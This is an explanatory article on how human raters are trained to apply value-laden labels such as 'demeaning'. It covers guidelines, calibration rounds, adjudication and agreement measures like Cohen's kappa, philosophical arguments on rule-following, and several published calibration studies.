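# How raters learn to apply value-laden labels: calibration, gold examples, adjudication and guideline revision

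## What do raters do, and how is their consistency measured?

Raters attach labels to text, images or other material, which is known as data annotation. They examine an item, consult written instructions and pick a label from a fixed list. Research groups and technology companies commission this work and use the labels to train and test AI models. Online platforms use similar labels to decide which posts stay up. Bad labels do damage in each case. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a survey of papers that introduced text datasets, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) note that a model tuned on faulty labels can misinform its users and that a faulty benchmark makes comparisons between models unfair.

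A label is value-laden if a rater cannot apply it without evaluating something. "Harmful", "respectful" and "demeaning" are typical examples, whereas two people who read French will agree on whether a sentence is in French. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023), a UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research dataset of 5,000 AI-generated texts, defines content as demeaning if it insults, disrespects or damages the reputation of a demographic group, or of an individual whom readers may take to belong to one. The definition helps, but a rater who is unsure what counts as demeaning will probably also be unsure what counts as disrespect.

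In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot to write a farewell card for a colleague, and the card includes the sentence "Dana kept up with the engineers remarkably well for a mother of three." Two raters who have read the definition of "demeaning" must decide whether the label applies. One sees a compliment and answers no, while the other thinks the compliment works only if mothers usually fall behind, and answers yes.

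### What a guideline contains

Klie and colleagues distinguish the annotation scheme, which lists the available labels, from the guideline proper, which explains when to use each one. Raters often receive the two together, and "guideline" in the broad sense covers both, along with any rating scales and printed examples. A guideline may fit on one screen for crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online, but it can run to many pages for complicated tasks.

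*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) describes the decisions involved in writing a guideline for labels like "demeaning". The writer must choose which social groups and which kinds of remark the task covers, then define every term closely enough for the raters who will use it. Writers commonly add examples, counterexamples and edge cases because raters can still interpret definitions differently.

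In the FairPrism task, raters judged the human's message and the AI's reply separately. They rated how demeaning each one was on a three-point scale (not at all, somewhat or very), named the group it targeted, and noted whether it generalized about that group or concerned one person. According to Corvi and colleagues, the guideline reserved "very" for demeaning text about a group and assigned "somewhat" to demeaning text about an individual whom readers might assume to be a member.

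This rule is hard to apply to Dana's card. The card names one person, which suggests "somewhat", but "for a mother of three" relies on a view of mothers in general, which suggests "very". A rater who reads the sentence as praise won't consider either label.

### The course of an annotation programme

Most careful programmes go through similar stages. Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches, checking each batch and fixing any problems found. Suppose a team wants labels for 10,000 chatbot outputs, including the farewell card.

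The team first drafts a guideline and runs a pilot study, a small trial in which the managers often do the labeling themselves. Klie and colleagues advise filling the pilot with difficult items, since changing the guideline later may force the team to relabel old material. They also cite the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that managers who run their own pilot may rely on knowledge they never wrote down, which later raters will not have.

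Next, the raters practise in a calibration round. They all label the same items independently, then compare the results and discuss the differences. If five raters split three to two over Dana's card, for example, both sides would have to give their reasons.

Raters then often take a test on gold items, whose labels the team has fixed in advance, usually by asking experts. Raters who miss too many get more training or leave the project. The team can also mix gold items unannounced into the main work to catch raters whose standards have drifted.

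In production, raters label most of the material, usually alone. Several raters may label the same item; in FairPrism, three did. When they disagree and the team wants a single label, choosing that label is called adjudication. The simplest method is a majority vote. Teams can also give the item to an expert, or use a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability and weights the votes accordingly. Some teams keep all the labels instead. Fleisig and colleagues published every rater's judgment because they regarded disagreement about harm as information worth keeping.

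For some items, a vote doesn't settle how raters should label similar cases later. A rater may then escalate the item, which means passing it up to someone with authority to decide. A manager might rule that praise counts as demeaning when it depends on low expectations of a group. That ruling decides the label of Dana's card and also applies to every backhanded compliment still in the queue. If the manager writes it into the guideline, the programme has reached its last stage, revision, and the team must ask whether the labels from earlier batches still stand before it starts the next batch.

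### Measuring agreement

A team checks whether raters apply a label consistently by giving some of them the same items and counting how often their labels match. The raw percentage is simple to understand, but people can easily read too much into it, because two raters who call nearly everything harmful will match most of the time even if neither reads the items.

Agreement coefficients correct for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters, and both Klie and colleagues and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, give its formula:

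$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 outputs as "harmful" or "not harmful" and agree on 80 of them. Their kappa still depends on how often they use each label.

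| | Each rater says "harmful" 50 times | Each rater says "harmful" 80 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 40 | 70 |
| Both say "not harmful" | 40 | 10 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.375 |

If two raters each say "harmful" half the time, they agree on that label by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases, and on "not harmful" in another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and with observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each says "harmful" 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

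The same 80 matches score much lower in the second case because the raters mostly agree on the common label but do poorly on the rare one. They agreed on only 10 of the 30 items that at least one of them labeled "not harmful", compared with 40 of 60 in the first case.

Two other coefficients appear often. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, pools all the raters' labels to estimate chance, and can handle missing labels and any number of raters. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that falls as one label comes to dominate, whereas kappa's estimate rises. For the right-hand column of the table, alpha is 0.38 and AC1 is 0.71, so agreement across the same 100 pairs of labels could be described as rather poor or quite good, depending on the coefficient. Alpha can also be surprisingly low in a small sample. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff,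 2011) works through an example by hand in which two raters agree on six items out of ten, and alpha is only 0.095.

The gap between coefficients is widest when almost every item gets the same label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports an attribute on which the raters agreed about 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of exactly zero in subsets where one rater gave every item the same label. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so the numerator of kappa is zero. Both papers treat the low kappa as an artefact and rely more on AC1.

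That is reasonable up to a point, but if nearly all the items in a sample deserve the same label, the sample offers almost no evidence that the raters could recognize an exception, even if AC1 is high. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original measurement. It is safest to publish the counts as well as the coefficient.

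It is also unclear what counts as a good score. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, which Klie and colleagues reproduce, a kappa of 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.375 is "fair". Krippendorff asks for an alpha of at least 0.8 and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and find no theoretical foundation for them.

### Reliability and validity

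All of these coefficients measure reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent labeling gives the same result. On stricter accounts, new raters who had only the same documents would also have to give that result. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture what they are supposed to capture, and a programme can produce reliable labels that are not valid.

Suppose five raters have learned, from badly chosen examples, that text is demeaning only if it contains an insulting word. They label a hundred outputs, one of which states that women are like children and need a man to manage their money. All five mark it "not at all demeaning" because it has no insulting word, and they treat every similar output the same way. Their agreement is perfect and kappa is 1, but they are all wrong about these items. More raters with the same training would make the same mistake.

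James writes that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that low agreement need not mean careless work, since the item itself may be ambiguous. Klie and colleagues write that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. They add that nobody can measure validity directly, which is one reason teams report agreement instead.

Value-laden labels pose a further difficulty because competent people dispute the right answer. In one FairPrism text, a speaker compares women to Ferraris, which he admires but knows he will never get. Fleisig and colleagues counted the text as neither stereotyping nor demeaning. Corvi and colleagues count it as both because, they argue, it reduces women to objects of admiration. Raters trained on either view could reach a kappa of 1, so kappa cannot show which view is better. Choosing between them requires an argument about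 what "demeaning" ought to mean.

### What published datasets report

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labeled or written the material. Of the stages described above, these 298 papers mention agreement by far the most often, with 52% reporting some measure of it. Only 22% mention a pilot study and 18% mention training the raters. Fewer mention refining the scheme or guideline (10%), using control questions with known answers (9%), or giving raters feedback (8%).

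Many papers also don't explain how they combined several raters' opinions about an item into one label. Among the papers to which adjudication applied, 34% used majority voting, 14% had someone settle the labels by hand, and 46% described the method unclearly or not at all.

About half of the papers that report an agreement figure do not interpret it. Where papers used Krippendorff's alpha, most values were below 0.667, the level under which Krippendorff regards labels as unreliable.

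These percentages cover only what was reported, and Klie and colleagues assume that many more projects used training and feedback than mentioned them. But their sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so they expect the wider field to look worse. Another limitation is that Klie labeled all the papers himself, over more than 100 hours and several rounds of checking, so agreement between raters could not be computed. His labels included a value-laden overall grade for each project, and about 30% were graded "subpar".

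Published studies often report how far raters agreed, but seldom how they came to agree. When different people apply a label such as "demeaning" alike, does that consistency come from the written guideline or from the practice, correction and argument that surround it? If it comes from the practice, correction and argument, what do raters learn from them that they could not have learned by reading the guideline?

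## Why can a written guideline not settle its own application?

When raters disagree about an item like Dana's card, the team usually looks at the guideline first. If one rater reads "remarkably well for a mother of three" as a compliment and another reads it as an insult, the definition of "demeaning" may be too loose and need another clause. Adding one often helps, but raters also have to interpret the new clause when they apply it to the next item.

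### The regress

Call the rater who saw a compliment Tom and the rater who saw an insult Ines. Both accept the FairPrism definition, under which text that disrespects a group is demeaning. They disagree about whether the card disrespects mothers, so the team explains "disrespects":

*Clause 1: Text disrespects a group if it presents the group's members as less able than other people.*

Tom is unmoved, because the card presents Dana as very able. Ines replies that it presents mothers as less able, since otherwise there would be nothing remarkable about Dana. They now disagree about "presents", and the team tries again:

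*Clause 2: Text presents a group as less able if its praise of one member makes sense only on the assumption that most members would do worse.*

Tom points out that three children take up a great deal of time. Most mothers of three might do worse simply because they are busy, and busy people aren't less able. So the team has to separate ability from circumstances:

*Clause 3: A remark about a group's circumstances counts as a remark about its ability unless the writer would plausibly have said the same of other people in those circumstances.*

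Tom thinks the writer would have told a man that he kept up remarkably well for a father of three, but Ines has never heard anyone say that. They now disagree about what "plausibly" means, so the guideline will need a fourth clause to explain the word.

These clauses help. Clause 2 would probably settle "He's very articulate for an immigrant", because Tom can't attribute that praise to a shortage of time. But someone still has to apply any clause the team writes.

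One way to try to stop the regress is to write a guideline that requires almost no judgment. Suppose raters must mark text as demeaning whenever it contains the words "for a" followed by the name of a group. They would mark "Entry is free for a pensioner" as demeaning and miss "Dana never let her children hold the team back". Raters would agree closely, but they would be labelling a turn of phrase, whether or not the text was demeaning.

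### Wittgenstein's pupil

A written guideline can fail to settle its own application even when it contains no vague words such as "disrespect". The best-known example of this problem, from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, contains none. It concerns rule-following, which Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes as acting in particular cases while something general seems both to guide and to constrain us. A rater applying a guideline to an item is in that position.

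In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (2009), first published in 1953, a teacher trains a pupil to write out number series. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the teacher checks his understanding with numbers up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher tells him to look at what he is doing, he is puzzled, because he thinks he has gone on in the same way. Perhaps, Wittgenstein suggests, the pupil naturally takes the order to mean that the step grows by 2 at every thousand, so that he should start adding 4 when he reaches 1000 and 6 when he reaches 2000. Repeating the old examples won't help, since they all fit this reading.

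The teacher probably never thought about the pupil writing 1002 after 1000, and certainly did not think about each of the infinitely many other steps. The teacher had in mind something general, such as "always write the next number but one", and the pupil believes that he has done this too. They disagree about what the general instruction requires after 1000, so appealing to what the teacher meant only restates the instruction and cannot settle the matter.

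Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox. If every new step needs an interpretation of the rule, then any step, including 1004, fits the rule under one interpretation and violates it under another. It would then make no sense to speak of following or breaking the rule.

He rejects that conclusion and traces the paradox to the mistaken assumption that people always interpret a rule before acting on it. An interpretation, as he uses the word, replaces one expression of a rule with another, as Clauses 1 to 3 did. If understanding a rule always meant replacing its expression with another, it would never lead to an action. So there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and people show it in what they do from case to case.

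Wittgenstein's example is a signpost. A walker follows it without first consulting a theory of arrows, because other people trained her to react to signposts that way and because there is a custom of using them. When someone lacks a concept altogether, Wittgenstein says, he teaches it through examples and exercises. The learner copies what he does, and he responds with agreement, rejection, expectation or encouragement. He adds that this communicates no less than he knows himself, so the teacher isn't holding back a more complete rule. If the learner keeps asking why, the teacher runs out of reasons and can say only that this is simply what he does.

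Communication requires people to agree in judgments as well as in definitions. Wittgenstein compares this with measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from stating results, but if people using the same method kept getting wildly different results, we would stop calling it measuring. Likewise, if two raters recited the same definition of "demeaning" but applied it to entirely different texts, we would doubt whether they shared a definition.

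The majority can still be wrong about an item. Wittgenstein denies that human agreement decides what is true, and says that people agree in their "form of life", roughly their common ways of acting and responding, rather than in their opinions. He also distinguishes following a rule from thinking one is following it, so a whole team can think it is applying "demeaning" correctly and be wrong.

Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians don't quarrel over whether somebody has followed a rule, but raters do quarrel over what counts as "demeaning", as do people outside annotation. Arithmetic depends on people agreeing in their judgments, and they only partly agree on how to apply a value-laden label.

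### Kripke's sceptic

The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical argument from these passages in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with a sum. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

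$$
x \text{ quus } y =
\begin{cases}
x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57,\\
5 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

If so, she should answer 5 to stay faithful to her past usage. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic grants that she remembers all of them perfectly and knows everything about her own mind, then asks which fact shows that she meant plus.

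She might say that she learned a general procedure for adding and memorized it. The sceptic replies that the procedure also consists of words or symbols, and that she may have meant those in a deviant way too. The regress that arose with the clauses therefore also arises with a procedure she holds in her mind.

She might reply instead that she was disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. He also objects that dispositions concern what she will do, and people are often disposed to make mistakes, whereas what she means by "plus" is supposed to bear on what she ought to answer.

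Kripke's sceptic also rejects mental images, special feelings, the greater simplicity of addition and several other candidates for the fact that determines what a speaker means. The sceptic's conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, is that nothing in a speaker's behavior, mind or social life determines what she means. Kripke finds it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. He offers a "sceptical solution", which gives up the search for such a fact and tries to keep ordinary talk about meaning, largely by pointing to how members of a community check one another's answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke was expounding an argument that had struck him and endorsed neither the scepticism nor the solution. Wittgenstein probably would not have recognized the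 argument as his own, since he blames the paradox on a misunderstanding.

An annotation team doesn't need to know what makes it true that Tom means *demeaning* by "demeaning", only whether he will apply the label as the other raters do. But Kripke's example has a practical counterpart. Suppose that Tom has labeled fifty gold items correctly and that none of them involved praise. His record fits the standard "demeaning" and the standard "demeaning, unless phrased as a compliment" equally well. Kripke grants that the hypothesis about quus is wild, but a real rater could plausibly exempt compliments.

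### Good shots and value words

The literary theorist Stanley Fish gives an example that is much closer to a guideline than a number series is. In *Fish v. Fiss*, an essay on whether rules constrain the people who interpret them, a coach tells a novice basketball player to take only good shots. When the novice asks what a good shot is, the coach says it is one taken close to the basket with no opponent in the way. In the last seconds of the game, with his team one point behind, the novice holds on to the ball because he has no such shot. The coach then has to add that a bad shot can be a good one when time is running out. In a later game the novice follows this advice and misses, although a teammate was free under the basket, so the coach has to amend the instruction again.

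Fish argues that the amendments to the coach's rule have no natural end, but that players stop needing them once they can see what a situation calls for. By then the novice understands what the rule was for because he has learned how to play basketball, and he could not have worked this out from the rule.

Because experienced players can still recite rules, they may seem to play by consulting them. *The Uses of Theory* (Fish, 1987) mocks this idea with a baseball announcer, probably a former player, who describes the pitcher and the second baseman as applying underlying principles. The same doubt applies to raters. If Ines cites Clause 2 to support her label, she may have used it to choose the label, or she may have winced at the card and found the clause afterwards.

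Fish's basketball example does not fully apply to raters. A coach and a novice who disagree about which shots are good can still agree on who won by looking at the scoreboard, but raters have no similar check on how they use the label "demeaning".

John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) applies Wittgenstein's argument to value words. McDowell doubts that someone who does not understand the attitude a value word expresses can always learn to apply the word to new cases. He is arguing against the view that a value word has two separable parts, a description that picks out certain things and an attitude towards them, so that an outsider could sort new cases by learning the description alone. The things that fall under a value word may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms. For example, a slur, a backhanded compliment and a pointed silence look and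 sound quite different, but they all treat people as counting for less. Someone who had no idea why that matters would see a miscellaneous list and could not extend it.

McDowell's argument, if correct, explains why the word-list rule failed and why longer neutral rules would fail in less obvious ways. It does not require raters to share the community's feelings. An anthropologist can learn what counts as an insult in a village without being insulted, if she understands what the villagers mind. McDowell shows that we have no right to assume that some neutral description matches the pattern, but he does not prove that none could. Somebody might find one that works well enough for a particular label on a particular batch of text.

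### Three accounts of consistent labeling

None of this tells us how much of the consistency in a real programme comes from the guideline. There are at least three accounts.

According to the text account, better wording reduces disagreement among raters, even if it can't settle every case. Suppose that raters disagree on 200 outputs in 1,000, that a clause about backhanded praise settles 80 of them, and that a clause about quotation settles another 50. The team still has 70 disputes and can't expect to remove them all, but it has made progress through clauses that any new rater can read and any critic can inspect. A defender can also cite Wittgenstein, who remarks that a doubt may be possible without anyone having it. Infinitely many readings of a clause are conceivable, but if competent readers all choose the same one, the others cause no disagreement.

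**The initiation account**, which comes from Wittgenstein, McDowell and Fish, holds that raters become consistent by being drawn into a way of judging that others already have. They see cases, try judging them and receive corrections until they notice what the others notice, much as Thomas Kuhn thought scientists learn from worked examples. On this account, they come to share standards of correction as well as matching answers, and any member of the group can appeal to those standards against any other. Ines can tell her own trainer, "You called the same joke demeaning last week", and the trainer has to answer her. The guideline then works as a reminder for people who already know roughly what it is about.

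**The habit account** comes from the philosopher Stephen Turner, whose book *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) attacks the idea that groups share a tacit understanding. His main objection is that nobody has described a plausible way for such an understanding to pass from one person to another. A trainer can only see what a rater does and approve or disapprove, and the rater adjusts in whatever way comes naturally to him. Tom might learn to ask whether anyone would say the same of a father, while another rater learns to imagine her mother reading the text. Even if both then pass every test, we need not suppose that they share an understanding. *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory* quotes Turner's alternative, which is habit. On this view, correction gives each rater a habit of their own, and the habits happen to produce matching labels.

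This objection is serious because saying that raters "share a practice" can easily amount to repeating that they agree. In *Explaining Practices*, Ylikoski (2003) accepts Turner's arguments against the common use of practices as explanations, but holds that the concept has plenty of other legitimate uses. On that view, we can say that a team shares a labeling practice, as long as we don't cite the practice as the hidden cause of its agreement. The causes would have to be particular events, such as a trainer correcting Tom about compliments.

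Turner's critics think he gives up too much. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) calls his alternative "needlessly atomistic" because it relies on individual habits to explain everything. Kripke's objection to dispositions also applies to the habit account. A habit is something a person will do, and five raters can have the same bad one. If they all overlook demeaning text that contains no insulting word, their habits match, but the account still has to explain what makes them wrong. Turner could answer that people also learn to call things wrong, and that other people's habits of objecting are all the explanation we need. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough. The dispute matters for annotation mainly because the initiation account leads us to expect something extra from raters who can argue with one another, and the habit account does not.

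### From the regress to annotation

The regress establishes that if raters apply a guideline alike, something besides the guideline contributes to their agreement. The claim that this comes from the programme's own training needs much more support.

Raters have already spent twenty or thirty years learning from parents, teachers and friends what is rude, kind or tactless. Wittgenstein's walker needed training to follow signposts, but not separate training for each one. Similarly, an ordinary upbringing in a language might give raters all they need to apply a decent guideline in the same way, and calibration rounds might add almost nothing. The text account would then hold in practice, even though the philosophical argument against self-applying text would remain sound.

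The regress is also too general to explain why value-laden labels are troublesome. It applies equally to the instruction "Mark every sentence that is in French", yet raters who know French will agree on nearly all of those sentences without training. The trouble with "demeaning" must therefore have another source, most likely that people grow up with more varied ideas of what is insulting than of what counts as French.

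The argument also does not favor training over text as a source of information. The pupil who wrote 1004 had been given plenty of examples, exercises and tests, all of which fitted his wrong continuation. A calibration round of forty items is finite too, and an oral explanation can be misunderstood as easily as a printed one. Any advantage of training must lie in its effect on people. They do apply a rule alike more often after training, but philosophical argument cannot establish this.

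Upbringing is probably enough for recognizing open abuse, which almost everyone can do. It cannot teach raters a distinction that the team has invented, such as FairPrism's rule that "very demeaning" applies only to text about a group, although one sentence in the guideline can. Dana's card is harder because Tom and Ines are both competent speakers of English with normal upbringings, and their upbringings lead them to different answers. If the programme's training teaches raters something that neither the guideline nor their knowledge of English does, the effect should show up on items like this one.

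### What each account predicts

None of these philosophers was writing about annotation programmes, so the predictions below extend their views to a new case. The predictions concern contested items, because all three accounts lead us to expect agreement on easy ones.

| Situation | Text account | Initiation account | Habit account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer has only the text | Labels come close to those of trained raters, and closer as the text improves | Labels differ from those of trained raters, and more text helps little | Labels depend on the newcomer's earlier habits |
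| A new kind of item arrives | Raters agree if a clause covers it and scatter if none does | Trained raters mostly agree even without a clause | Raters agree if it resembles items on which someone corrected them, and scatter otherwise |
| The team changes the wording | Labels change as soon as raters read it | Labels change little until raters have worked through cases together | Old labels persist until new corrections break the habit, at a different pace for each rater |
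| Two teams share one guideline | The teams agree with each other about as well as internally | Each team agrees internally, and the teams differ | The teams agree as far as their trainers gave similar corrections |

The text account will be easier to distinguish from the other two than those two will be from each other. If people who have only the document give contested items the same labels as trained raters do, there is little case for training. Changing the wording is an even cleaner test, because a team can alter one clause and keep the raters, items and training the same.

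The initiation and habit accounts give different predictions mainly for new kinds of item. If raters trained only on written text then receive cartoons, those who have learned what "demeaning" is about should be able to apply the label to cartoons, while a habit formed on sentences might not extend that far. But a defender of the habit account can always say afterwards that the raters' habits were broader than anyone had thought, so they need to state in advance how far the habit should extend. A more informative test would train one group with only right-or-wrong feedback and let another discuss the same items, with the same final labels. If both groups then did equally well on cartoons, it would be unclear what the talk of shared standards had added.

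In all four situations, an experimenter could mistake the effect of a newcomer's upbringing for the effect of the guideline. A newcomer who matches the trained raters after reading the guideline may have learned from it, or may have grown up around people like those raters. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need newcomers from several backgrounds and a second such group that labels the same items given only the word "demeaning".

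## What happens in a calibration round, and what do raters learn from it?

A calibration round is the practice session before the main work, and it is a good place to look at whether training teaches raters anything beyond the guideline. Suppose that Tom, Ines and three other raters label a practice batch that includes Dana's card.

### A round, step by step

The team first chooses a small batch for everyone to label. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three raters practised on five recorded conversations with a customer-service voice agent. In *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), two raters started with 29 school science lessons. A random batch resembles the production queue, but it may contain only one item like Dana's card. A batch of hard items gives the raters more to argue about, but they will agree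 less often than they would in production, so the batch's kappa is not a reliable forecast of production agreement.

Each rater then labels the batch alone. If Tom saw that Ines had marked the card "very demeaning", he might change his answer, and the team would never learn that the two disagreed. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a study of whether chatbots gave people practical help or merely comforted them, Ariel and Laban (2026) also ask raters to justify each highest or lowest score in a sentence or two. Raters who have done this come to the meeting with reasons they formed before hearing anyone else's.

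The team now puts the answers side by side. In this invented batch, 0 means "not at all demeaning", 1 means "somewhat" and 2 means "very":

| Item | Tom | Ines | Joan | Kofi | Marta | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana kept up with the engineers remarkably well for a mother of three." | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "He's very articulate for an immigrant." | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Get one of the girls in accounts to take the minutes." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

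Meeting time is limited, so it makes sense to start with the items where scores differ most. In Ariel and Laban's main scoring, a difference of two points or more on a four-point scale triggers adjudication, and the two raters must discuss the item and agree on a score. The same rule would work just as well for choosing what to discuss in a calibration meeting. Under it, the raters would discuss Dana's card and skip the sentence about the immigrant. They would also skip the request for "one of the girls", which all five scored 0. Some readers would call that request demeaning, but raters won't find a mistake they all make if they start from their disagreements.

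Once Tom and Ines have repeated their arguments about the card, the team has to decide how to read the guideline from now on. It might adopt the rule that praise is demeaning if it depends on low expectations of a group.

Teams differ in what they do with such a decision. The three raters trained by Sayyad and colleagues met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements, one rating scale at a time, and agreed on interpretations. They left the rubric unchanged and kept only informal notes. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) updated the guideline after every meeting.

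The raters then label a new batch. If Tom labels Dana's card again, he may just remember how the argument ended. A new sentence, such as "She's surprisingly good with computers for a grandmother", better tests whether he can apply the decision elsewhere.

The team repeats these steps, but if it stops as soon as a batch's kappa reaches 0.7, the raters may have passed by luck. Suppose their true kappa stays at 0.65 and the estimate from each small batch has a standard error of 0.06. Each batch then has about a one-in-five chance of producing a kappa of 0.7 or more. Over four batches, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will, and the team would wrongly announce that calibration had worked. Ariel and Laban also aim for 0.7, but they measure kappa on all the responses that two raters scored, so they aren't tempted to stop after a lucky batch.

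### How far agreement rises

Li and colleagues report the largest improvement. Their two raters, both science education researchers, scored lessons on 13 criteria from an established rubric for teaching materials, drawing on official reviews of the units. At first, kappa was 0.227 and the raters agreed on 60.6% of the scores. A senior researcher then led two meetings in which the raters reviewed their disagreements, clarified the boundaries between scores and agreed on common decision rules. When they scored the lessons again, kappa rose to 0.724 and agreement to 89.7%.

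However, the second attempt used the same 29 lessons. The raters had already discussed the disputed scores and revised their first answers, so some of the improvement may come from memory. The kappa of 0.858 from the main coding, when both raters independently scored 24 lessons, is more convincing. What they learned in the meetings seems to have lasted.

Na and colleagues used ten new dialogues in each of four rounds, so their two raters could not rely on memory of earlier ones. The raters read conversations in which distressed people sought support, and classified each remark by the psychological defence it displayed, on levels from immature to mature. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.496 in the first round, fell to 0.426 after a change to a simpler evaluation procedure, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667.

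Each round contained only about 115 remarks, too few to establish that the raters learned steadily after one setback. By a rough calculation, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so the dip could be noise, and the overall gain of 0.17 is at the edge of what chance could produce. Kappa on the full set of 2,336 remarks was 0.639, close to the last two rounds, but by then the raters could see labels suggested by an automated system, which may have increased their agreement.

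Averages can also hide differences between raters. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, asked seven graduate trainees, most of them in clinical psychology, to score chatbot replies to people seeking counseling. The 20 attributes included whether a reply showed accurate empathy and whether it pushed a solution on the user. The trainees scored one set of replies, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then scored a second set. An appendix confirms that the two sets were different, though the main text is ambiguous.

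In both rounds, Badawi and colleagues compared the trainees' labels with labels set by three experts. Six trainees' agreement with the experts rose, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh trainee's fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the team dropped that person from the panel. Average agreement across all seven rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. The panel's published figure, which leaves out the seventh trainee, is 78.8%, so about a quarter of the improvement came from removing a rater rather than from learning.

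The two trainees who gained most had started at 68.3% and 70.8%, near the bottom of the group. They may have had the most to learn, but they may also have had an unlucky first round, in which case their scores would probably have risen without a workshop.

Agreement can also be very poor after a calibration meeting. The three raters in the voice-agent study then scored 209 recordings on eight scales, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08, roughly chance level. Sayyad and colleagues mostly attribute this to a ceiling effect. When nearly every recording gets the top score, alpha is low for the same reason kappa is low when one label dominates.

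That explanation fits the scale for handling accents, where the average score was 4.88 out of 5 and all three raters were within a point of one another on 88.5% of recordings. It does not fit the scale for sound quality during interruptions, where the average was 3.20 and the raters were that close on only 17.7% of recordings. On speech clarity, one rater gave an average of 3.74 and another 4.85, so those two were applying noticeably different standards. On two other scales, overall fidelity and adaptation to the caller's pace, Sayyad and colleagues conclude that people disagreed about what the rubric meant. The meeting evidently hadn't resolved that disagreement, although the later scores alone can't show whether it had reduced it.

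### Why a higher kappa is hard to explain

None of these four studies compared its raters with a similar group that had no calibration meeting. Raters get better at most tasks by repeating them, and a comparison group would have shown how much raters improve with practice alone.

A fresh batch may also be easier or harder than the one before. In the science lessons, the same raters, with the same training and rubric, had a first-attempt kappa of 0.327 on a high-school unit and 0.131 on a middle-school unit. The 0.196 difference is larger than the total gain Na and colleagues found over four rounds. Reusing the old batch keeps the difficulty constant, but then raters may again be working from memory. A team could avoid both problems by preparing two batches and giving half the raters one first and half the other.

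Calibration rounds often change the written guidance as well as the raters. After the meetings, the science raters had new decision rules, and the raters of psychological defences had a revised guideline. Someone who thinks raters learn mainly from the text could therefore argue that the new wording produced the improvement and that emailing it to the raters would have been enough.

The results partly fit that suspicion. Both studies with large gains in kappa changed the instructions. Badawi and colleagues kept their scoring scheme fixed, and average agreement with the experts rose by about four percentage points before they dropped anyone. Sayyad and colleagues also kept their rubric fixed, and their raters ended up with almost no agreement beyond chance. The tasks and measures differ too much for a fair comparison, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to assume that discussion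 caused the gains.

The most direct test would be to give one group of raters the revised text and another group the revised text plus the meeting. If both groups then did equally well on new items, the meeting would have been useful for working out what to write but unnecessary for teaching it to raters.

### What raters pick up

Some of what raters learn in calibration is easy to write down. Ariel and Laban's published manual lists eight errors that calibration revealed. These included mistaking long replies for useful ones, giving full credit to advice such as "talk to your doctor", and marking replies down for being blunt. Each of these errors has an obvious remedy that fits in a sentence.

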